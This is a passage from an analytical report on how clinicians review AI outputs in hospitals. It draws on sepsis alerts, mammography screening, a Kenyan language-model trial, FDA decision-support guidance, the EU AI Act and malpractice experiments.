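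The interviews in the same study give better evidence that some checks work. One chief physician noticed that the written summary listed digestive disease as a factor although the patient's record showed none, an error she could confirm in seconds. Another participant saw that the model gave weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone, which she rarely considered, and said this would prompt her to read more about them. Neither example shows that the participant could tell whether the predicted risk was right.

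### What clinicians ask for

Developers often try to earn trust with technical information, which may not be what clinicians most want. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. For example, a physician who knows that a model is 85% accurate still doesn't know whether a predicted risk of 35% is a reason to call a colleague.

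The clinicians' needs also varied with their role. They learned about a system partly by experimenting with it, which is a sensible way to find out what it does, but occasional trials can mislead them about how often it is wrong.

*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) describes what seven resident doctors and nurses in intensive care in Bristol wanted from these systems. They asked for a brief summary, with more detail on request, inside the software they already used. They preferred evidence to instructions. They also stressed that someone has to look at the patient from the end of the bed, because a confused patient who needs constant supervision can have normal readings.

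Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five clinical psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried out a model on four invented patients. The model used questionnaire answers to recommend treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It made each prediction 100 times with small random changes to its network, and the screen showed the spread of the results. The psychologists often mixed up the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they correctly took a wide or overlapping spread to mean that the case needed another look.

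Kelly and colleagues describe a "trust journey" in which the psychologists tried to understand the model, weighed the risks and then decided when to rely on it. They would let it send clear cases on to an interview but not turn anyone away. All five felt the lack of the patients' own written comments, which the model did not use. A questionnaire might point clearly to depression while the comments showed that the patient was seeking help for something the clinic didn't treat.

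The explanation was most helpful for a patient whose questionnaire scores were all low. It showed that the patient had ticked a box to report a phobia, which several psychologists had overlooked. They could confirm this in the record, so they did not have to rely on the model alone.

Agreement with the model also increased trust, though it was a weaker reason. One psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it", then wondered whether they and the model might both be wrong. The worry was justified because the two opinions were not independent. Both relied on the same questionnaires, and the model had learned from treatment choices made by psychologists at the clinic.

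### When statements and behaviour differ

Interviews are useful for learning what clinicians think is missing, but they don't reliably predict how clinicians will respond to an error. A doctor in Bristol said that the team would "respectfully ignore" a suggestion that didn't fit the patient. Physicians in the mock ward usually ignored extreme doses, but in the experiments on diagnosis, many followed wrong advice because they didn't recognise the error.

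Another doctor in Bristol said they would trust a recommendation to discharge a patient more if the system listed factors in its favour. That is not a reason to provide such a list, because the factors could all be accurate and the patient still unfit to leave. Accurate descriptions of X-rays similarly made readers more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that gives clinicians the explanations they ask for should still test how often those explanations lead them to accept a wrong answer.

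Clinicians' warnings about themselves may be more reliable. A third doctor in Bristol feared that a system offering three options would make it harder to think of a fourth. The radiologists who usually adopted the first of five listed diagnoses may be an example of this effect.

It is also unclear how often physicians would check at the bedside, though many in the sepsis study said they would. Physicians in the mock ward did not look back at the monitor or chart, but the doses were so extreme that they had little reason to. A fairer test would use advice that looks reasonable but is wrong for a reason the physician can discover only at the bedside, as with the man on noradrenaline.

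Small studies are better at finding a behaviour than at measuring how common it is. If 30% of clinicians do something, a study of five has an 83% chance of including at least one of them. But if 7 of 24 participants ignore the AI, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 51%. The four patterns in the sepsis study are therefore useful as a list of behaviours to look for, but a hospital shouldn't use them to predict how many of its physicians will ignore the system.

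Simulated patients let researchers show physicians dangerous advice without harming anyone, and give them all the same case. Simulations can't reproduce a busy ward where the physician is responsible for the outcome and colleagues may notice what she misses, though some do include the team. *Human-AI teaming* describes one in Switzerland in which 180 intensive-care physicians and nurses, in teams of four, treated a mannequin together with an AI agent. But even a realistic simulation lasts only an hour or so, and a physician who checks every recommendation in that time may check very few after six months of mostly correct ones.

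## Systems in use: what happens to the review in hospitals

Once an AI system is in daily use, researchers can see what happens to patients, but they seldom know which of the system's outputs were wrong. Most studies at this stage therefore evaluate everything together, including the model, the screen, the staff and the rules about who must respond. Researchers can rarely tell how much the clinicians' review contributed.

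### One radiologist or two

Breast screening has some of the strongest evidence, from a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how 105,934 women were randomly assigned to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings on the images.

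| | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer that screening cleared. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support would not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish a reduction.

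AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in earlier results from the trial, radiologists had 44% less screen-reading work and screening found 29% more cancers. If workload means the number of readings, a 44% cut implies that about 88% of examinations had only one reader.

The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Radiologists may have caught some of the other 65 cancers years earlier than they otherwise would have, which could save lives, but others might never have caused symptoms. The higher sensitivity can't show how many were of each kind, because every additional cancer found at screening raises it. Even if the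 AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 78%.

This arrangement uses the AI to decide where a second opinion is most valuable. It is weakest when the AI scores a cancer as low risk, because only one radiologist reads that examination, and there may be no mark on the image to prompt a closer look. In the trial, cancers missed this way did not outweigh the gains overall. The trial does not show how often radiologists found cancers that the AI had scored low, which would measure *c*.

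### Sepsis alerts that need an answer

The best-documented system for a predicted risk is TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which monitors hospital records for signs of sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked at a 285-bed hospital in the northeastern United States. After an alert, the system prompts the physician to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information is available. The page lists the measurements the model used and stars the most important ones. The software chooses these by replacing each value with the population average and measuring how much the predicted risk changes.

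Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts, or about nine per hospital per day. Clinicians answered 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they answered, so a physician who answered without thinking would be right more often by dismissing every alert than by confirming every one. Habitual dismissal may therefore be a greater danger here than automation bias.

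Clinicians seem to have made little use of the stars. Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months, and found that they had too little time to explore such features. Some wrongly believed that the model only checked whether values had crossed fixed thresholds. None fully understood the model, and they didn't think that knowing its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They had come to trust it through experience, colleagues' recommendations and validation studies.

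They checked the alert against the patient instead. Following feedback from clinicians, the hospital's version of TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. Physicians can verify such an alert more easily, by examining the patient or repeating a blood test, but they lose some of the early warning that a prediction is meant to provide. An emergency physician also pointed out the system's limits: "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." The noradrenaline in the earlier example is one of the things it can't see.

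Other sepsis models have had a much worse reception. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but this fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Its predictions relied partly on signs that a clinician was already worried. An alert based on a physician's own suspicion gives her little new information, and she would be counting her own opinion twice if she took it as confirmation.

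The commentary attributes the difference between the two systems largely to nurses and intensivists having helped design TREWS, though it notes that the systems differ in several other ways. The 13% and the 89% are also not directly comparable, because acknowledging an alert is not the same as answering it. But alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many unhelpful alerts, plausibly explains part of the difference. One physician told Henry and colleagues that the hospital's previous, rule-based alert kept prompting for another lactate test even after she or a colleague had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

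### Why patients did better after prompt confirmation

A companion study by Adams and colleagues, also from 2022, looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital than the rest, after adjustment for how ill they were. The study did not randomly assign patients to prompt confirmation, although the 2026 commentary describes it as a trial that showed reduced mortality.

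An invented example shows how such a difference can arise even when confirmation has no effect. Suppose half of 2,000 patients have a clear case of sepsis, and 10% of them die. The other half have an unclear case, perhaps because cancer or heart failure obscures it, and 20% of them die. Physicians promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the unclear ones.

| | Confirmed promptly | Confirmed late or never |
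|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 800 | 200 |
| Unclear cases | 400 | 600 |
| Deaths | 160 | 140 |
| Death rate | 13.3% | 17.5% |

Patients whose alerts are confirmed promptly are 24% less likely to die, even though confirmation has no effect on anyone. Statistical adjustment can remove the difference only if the record shows how clear each case was, and much of that information comes from seeing the patient. Short-staffed wards may also confirm alerts late and give worse care in other ways. If physicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, however, the comparison will understate the benefit of prompt confirmation.

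Even if prompt confirmation does save lives, it may do so because of the antibiotics that followed. The study would then show that recognising sepsis early helps patients, which few physicians doubt, but not that asking physicians for an answer made them recognise it.

Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a single-centre trial in Thailand. With an AI alert, 68% of sepsis patients in the emergency department received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that the alert sped up treatment. But the measure covers only patients who had sepsis, not others who received antibiotics they didn't need, so it can show a gain in *k* but not a loss in *c*. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*,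 a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. This result is for the alerts as a whole, not for physicians' review.

Hospitals are already using AI prediction systems, before any trial has isolated the effect of physicians' review. Bayesian Health, a company that grew out of the work on TREWS, sells a system for detecting sepsis. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that 13 of its hospitals were using it and that more would follow. MedCity News (2026) lists the University of Rochester and MemorialCare among other users.

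### Nurses who screen alerts for the ward

Henry and colleagues note that clinicians typically respond to only 6% to 45% of a system's alerts unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff to them. At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, software estimates each ward patient's risk of deteriorating, and dedicated nurses at a remote centre review the records of patients above a threshold. The nurses contact the hospital's rapid-response team when they think a patient needs attention, so ward staff don't have to deal with the raw alerts.

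In 2020, Escobar and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on the staggered introduction of this programme at 19 hospitals. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals where the programme was running than at those that did not yet have it. This is a better comparison than the one for TREWS because it includes every patient above the threshold, however the staff responded. But it was not randomised, and it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the nurses' screening, the model or the rapid-response teams.

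When nurses screen alerts, they can also stop correct ones. Suppose that 380 of 1,000 alerts are right, roughly the share that physicians confirmed with TREWS, and that the nurses pass on 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Physicians then receive 590 alerts, of which 58% are right instead of 38%. They have better reason to take each alert seriously, but they never receive the alerts for 38 patients who needed attention. A hospital that screens alerts this way should therefore audit a sample of those its nurses stopped.

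### A language model that comments on every consultation

The largest randomised test of a language model in this group took place in primary care in Kenya. The reviewers were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to use the medical record with or without AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o.

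The officer did not have to ask for advice. The model checked her notes as she typed and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical concerns, along with suggestions that she could copy into the record. She was free to ignore this feedback and had no incentive to follow it. Half of the consultations lasted no more than 11 minutes, with or without the tool. The design is a form of human-first review, since the officer records at least part of her assessment before the feedback appears. But the model works only from what she has written, so it can't flag a symptom she never asked about.

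Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the raw difference, possibly because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

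A panel of six family physicians rated the records of 2,000 consultations, and those written with AI did score better on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same tool, covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* warns that an unusually high starting rate of errors and a non-standard way of measuring them may have inflated those reductions. Judging care from the notes is also harder when the tool helps to write them, because a suggestion can improve the note without changing what happens to the patient.

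The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts, in which the model had judged that something in the officer's notes was wrong or harmful.

| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | What the officer did | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow it | 232 |

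Each half of the table counts the same alerts separately, so the rows can't be read across. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 232 of these were refusals, so in at least 484 the officer had followed some or all of the advice. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, so at least 289 of the 573 partial responses were unjustified in the panel's view. Unlike the study of the AI Clinician, this trial could therefore assess whether clinicians had kept the right parts of the advice, and the panel often thought they had not.

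However, the panel could see the advice and may have favoured it for that reason. An officer can also know things that aren't in the record, for example that the patient can't afford a test or has already refused it. With only 42 unsafe recommendations, the trial could estimate *c* only roughly. If officers had followed half of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 65%.

### Emergency physicians who stopped opening the tool

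A review can also lapse because physicians stop looking at the output. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of Shaked, a system built on several language models, in two parallel emergency units with 1,138 patients. Physicians in one unit could open the tool for suggestions. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers recorded no adverse events, but physicians' use fell from 68% to 30%.

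The odds that a physician would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, use would fall from 68% to about 29% after five hours. Yesil, however, describes use as falling from 68% to 30% over the whole study, and attributes this to tiredness during shifts. If use did decline from week to week, the novelty may also have worn off. Hours worked are also not a direct measure of tiredness, since a physician late in a shift may need the tool less because she is finishing with patients whose problems she already understands.

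The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so physicians may have been saving the tool for decisions where they expected it to help. That would be sensible if they could recognise those decisions in advance. Pathologists under a ten-second countdown relied more on the AI, whose estimate was already on their screen. In the emergency department, physicians had to open the tool, so those in a hurry could avoid the extra work by leaving it closed. Time pressure can therefore lead physicians to rely too much on output that appears by default, and to skip output that they have to open.

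Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). In July 2026, the developers had told Ynetnews (*A New Era of Emergency Medicine*, 2026) that the system had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. It was then in its sixth month at the Rambam hospital in Haifa. Those claims concern different intervals from the trial's, so they could be true even though total length of stay did not change. But the trial, which had a comparison group, does not support a saving of that size.

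### When sign-off becomes nominal

Sign-off is nominal when a clinician approves an output without examining it. This is easier to allege than to prove. One clinician interviewed by Henry and colleagues feared that many people would soon follow a tool's instructions instead of assessing patients themselves, and said they had already seen this happen. This is one person's impression, which the interviews did not test.

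The Kenyan clinics provide firmer evidence that harmful advice can pass through a review. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before the randomised trial. The physicians found a harmful recommendation from the model in 115 consultations. Of these recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes, although clinicians changed their notes after only 38% of consultations overall.

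The clinicians' review failed to keep most of the harmful recommendations out of the record, but this does not show that they approved the advice unread. Some may have read it and agreed. In other cases, the model, which worked from the clinician's notes, may have repeated a harmful plan she had already written. A recommendation in the notes also does not prove that the patient received the treatment. In 118 consultations, a risk in the clinician's original notes was completely removed after clinicians used the same tool, but comparing 118 with 67 is not enough to judge the balance without knowing how serious each risk was.

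Time stamps could give hospitals better evidence of nominal sign-off. A physician who approves a page of text two seconds after opening it can't have read it. Long times don't rule out nominal sign-off, because a page can stay open for ten minutes while she talks to a relative.

### What a hospital's own records can show

Hospitals usually know how often clinicians accept an AI's output, but they can't tell from this rate whether clinicians are accepting the correct outputs. If an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 800 of them correct, and clinicians accept 800, they could have accepted every correct output, or only 600 correct ones and all 200 incorrect ones.

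| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 760 of 800 | 640 of 800 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 80% | 20% |

Clinicians in Hospital A review well, while those in Hospital B do no better than chance, but a manager who saw only the acceptance rate would think them equally good. Asking clinicians how much they trust the system would not reveal the difference either, although *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust relied mainly on self-report.

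To tell the hospitals apart, someone has to know which outputs were wrong. For predictions, the clinicians' own actions make this hard to determine. If a nurse responds to a deterioration alert and the patient recovers, the alert may have been false, or the nurse's response may have saved the patient's life. With a sepsis alert, the physician's confirmation can also influence the recorded diagnosis, so a wrong alert that she confirms may later be counted as correct. Similarly, annotators who see an AI's suggestions before labelling build its errors into the reference labels.

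A hospital can avoid part of this problem by running the model silently at first, then comparing that period with the one after the model becomes visible to clinicians. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) uses this design, with 86,884 hospital encounters before one sepsis model became visible and 14,254 afterwards. The later period ran only from late August to December 2024, so seasonal illness or changes in care could affect the comparison. To try to account for this, the study uses models trained on the earlier patients to estimate what would have happened without the alerts.

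Another way to measure how strongly an alarm influences physicians is to compare patients just below and just above its threshold. If the alarm sounds at a predicted risk of 40%, patients at 39% and 41% should be very similar apart from the alarm. If physicians call a senior colleague far more often for those at 41%, the alarm is probably the reason. Someone must still judge whether the additional calls were justified.

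To make that judgement, independent physicians could review a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the treating physician's response. The sample must be large and include patients who triggered no alert, or the reviewers will miss errors of omission. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, they would have to examine about 2,500 cases to find 50 errors. Even with 50 errors, an observed *c* of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Hospitals could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from cases in which two models disagree, provided they correct for this when they calculate the rate.

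Waiting for clinicians to report errors takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Griot and colleagues found in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* that clinicians sent less feedback once an AI assistant moved from a pilot into routine use. They recommend automated monitoring as well. A hospital that counted only complaints could mistake the drop in feedback for an improvement in the system.

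## What the rules require and who answers for an error

In the United States, a physician's review can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of software at all. The agency normally treats software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, is not binding but explains how the agency reads the law. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

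1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's judgement with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct that judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

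The fourth condition lets the physician's review substitute for the regulator's. This is reasonable for software that matches a patient to a published guideline, because the physician can read the guideline. It is much harder to justify for a risk model, since reviewers in the experiments often missed errors.

### What developers should show

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the professional four kinds of information:

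- what the product is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and why they are relevant
- how the developers built and tested it, in plain language, including the data they used and any patient groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable
- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as missing or corrupted values

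The most relevant information should come first, with more detail available on request, which is also what the intensive-care staff in Bristol wanted.

Developers don't have to make the model's calculations readable. At a town hall in March 2026, an official said that even a language model may meet the fourth condition (transcript: FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). But the software must provide more than a recommendation. In one of the guidance's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth condition because the physician can't see which information it used, whether the training data resemble her patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

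A list of weighted factors would supply the last of these, but the FDA does not ask developers to test whether such a list is faithful to the model. The advice about unknowns might not have helped the man on noradrenaline either. Software can warn that a value is missing only if it is programmed to look for one, and a drug that nobody has recorded yet looks the same as one that was never given.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

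The FDA counts errors of both commission and omission as automation bias. It reasons that urgency worsens the bias because the professional has no time to consider other information, so it does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth condition.

The guidance cites a 2004 conference paper for its point about urgency, and later evidence is mixed. Pathologists under a ten-second countdown relied somewhat more on the AI but did not overturn more of their own correct judgements. Having time does not guarantee a good review either. In the first trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered scores even with about 12 minutes per case.

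Lawyers disagreed about where the 2026 guidance deals with urgency. In the 2022 version, software for urgent decisions failed the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reported that the FDA had moved the limit on urgent uses to the fourth condition. An article in the National Law Review noted that the new text still applied it to the third in at least one place, perhaps by oversight.

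Both were describing the version of January 6, 2026. The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 and deleted the leftover wording, which the revision history lists as a minor correction. At the town hall, the FDA confirmed that urgency now counts only under the fourth condition. The guidance's examples can still confuse readers, because several describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4" without separating the reasons for each.

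The move matters because the FDA has relaxed its approach to the third condition. A specific output, such as a single risk score, still fails that condition. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. Urgent software fails the fourth condition, so it doesn't qualify. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

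### A sepsis alert and a long-term risk calculator

The guidance includes examples close to both of these. The calculator predicts future heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test.

| Condition | Real-time sepsis alert | Long-term risk calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met only if it avoids continuous or closely repeated readings | Met |
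| 2. Medical information | Met on the same terms | Met |
| 3. Supports judgement | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnostic output | Not met, because it gives a single score |
| 4. Independent review | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Met if it explains its basis |
| Result | Regulated as a device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |

The FDA counts hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements as a pattern, even when the software reads them from the patient's record. Many hospital warning systems would therefore fail the first condition too.

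The FDA would regulate the calculator if it predicted events in the next 24 hours, because a physician would have too little time to consider the basis of the score. But an official said at the town hall that not every 24-hour prediction would be regulated for this reason.

The invented patient's 35% risk of death is harder to classify. According to the FDA, a model doesn't become a regulated device just because physicians use it in intensive care. In the guidance's lung transplant examples, the FDA would not enforce the requirements for a one-year mortality estimate that helps with planning before surgery, but it would for an in-hospital estimate based on near real-time measurements and intended to guide immediate action. A model that helps a physician decide whether to call a senior colleague tonight resembles the in-hospital estimate. However, the classification depends on the developer's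 intended use, and a physician may well consult a planning score in an emergency.

### Oversight and explanation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight in addition to other regulation. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

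Awareness is a modest safeguard, since the physicians in Pakistan had already learned to evaluate AI output critically. Authority to override the output is probably more useful, but only if the physician recognises that it is wrong.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triage of emergency patients. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The later date would apply to a sepsis alert sold as such a device.

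Patients have a limited right to an explanation under the Act. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven recommendations, but Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III. For those uses, it entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. A patient whom a hospital ranked with an emergency triage system could therefore invoke it, while a patient whose scan was read with an AI medical device generally could not.

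The EU's data protection law also provides safeguards for people subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that most clinical AI falls outside this rule because a clinician formally makes the decision, so the oversight that is supposed to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation. If the clinician signs off without reviewing the AI's output, the patient may lose that claim and get no review in return. Ankolekar also warns that a clinician who has already deferred to the AI may only be passing on its conclusion when she explains the decision.

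### The reasonable physician

In both the United States and Germany, an injured patient who sues a physician generally has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A physician breaches the duty if she gives worse care than a competent physician would have given in the same circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. In the United States, lay jurors usually decide whether the physician breached the duty, after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, judges decide, relying heavily on court-appointed experts.

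This standard allows for honest error, as any standard for work with uncertain outcomes must. But in a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Christopher Myers and two co-authors argue that physicians who use AI face a harsher standard in practice. They describe an "almost superhuman" burden, according to a summary in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Health systems expect physicians to reduce errors by relying on AI, but also hold them responsible for knowing when to override it. A physician can be blamed for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice, and often cannot tell whether the advice is right.

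This goes too far as an account of the legal standard. If no competent physician could have recognised a wrong output, failing to recognise it isn't negligent. But Myers and his co-authors are also describing how people assign blame, and they cite research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. They want health organisations to carry more of the burden by providing checklists, tracking which uses of AI help patients, and letting physicians practise in simulations.

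### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with an AI increases the blame a physician receives for an error. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first experiment, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Participants blamed a radiologist more if an AI had detected the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, told the university that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had used no AI.

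The same group then tested whether the order of review matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with acute neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

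| How the radiologist read the scan | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Once, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Twice, before and after seeing it | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. Both radiologists missed the bleed, with the same consequences, but participants put less blame on the one who had missed it in two readings. This makes sense if jurors judge the radiologist's care as well as the outcome. A majority still sided with the patient when the radiologist had done two readings.

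The experiment can't show whether participants gave credit for the second look or for the independent first judgement, because the two came together. Participants also read a written case instead of sitting through a trial, and the AI was right. As AJMC (2026) notes, nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. It might even hurt her. If she reported a bleed and then withdrew the finding because the AI detected none, the record would show that she had given up a correct diagnosis.

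Participants in the earlier work were also more lenient if they knew the AI's error rates, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A juror who learns that most of an AI's flags are false alarms can better understand why a radiologist dismissed one.

### Judging treatment that departed from the AI's advice

For treatment decisions, an AI's agreement seems to offer physicians some protection. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In their version, a patient with ovarian cancer was harmed by chemotherapy at either a standard or a nonstandard dose. Participants rated from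 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The paper prints 60.07 for the third German physicians' rating, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

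For each dose, all three groups gave higher ratings when the AI had recommended it. Among the US public, ratings were 0.42 points higher for either dose. Among German physicians, they were about 0.8 points higher for the nonstandard dose, while the smaller difference for the standard dose could be due to chance. Every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly found the decisions reasonable even though the patient had been harmed.

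Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following AI advice that departs from standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the law need not be a barrier, because participants' ratings of accepting and rejecting such advice were statistically equivalent. But they counted ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, which is about 0.8 points for the US public. No two ratings in the US public column differ by that much. The result rules out a large penalty for following unusual advice, but there could still be a small one.

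### How fear of blame can change the review

Physicians act on what they think a court would do, and many worry about being sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for an AI's errors, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

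The experiments with radiologists suggest that this fear encourages following the AI's warnings. Suppose an AI flags 50 scans, of which 10 show real bleeding. A radiologist who follows every flag misses none of the 10 but sends 40 people for unnecessary follow-up. If she dismisses the 30 that look normal to her and is wrong about one, she spares 29 people the follow-up, but a jury would hear only about the patient whose bleed she missed. For brain bleeds, following every flag may still be right. For less dangerous findings, it could do more harm than good. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-jury studies, told Penn State that patients then face anxiety, discomfort and further tests.

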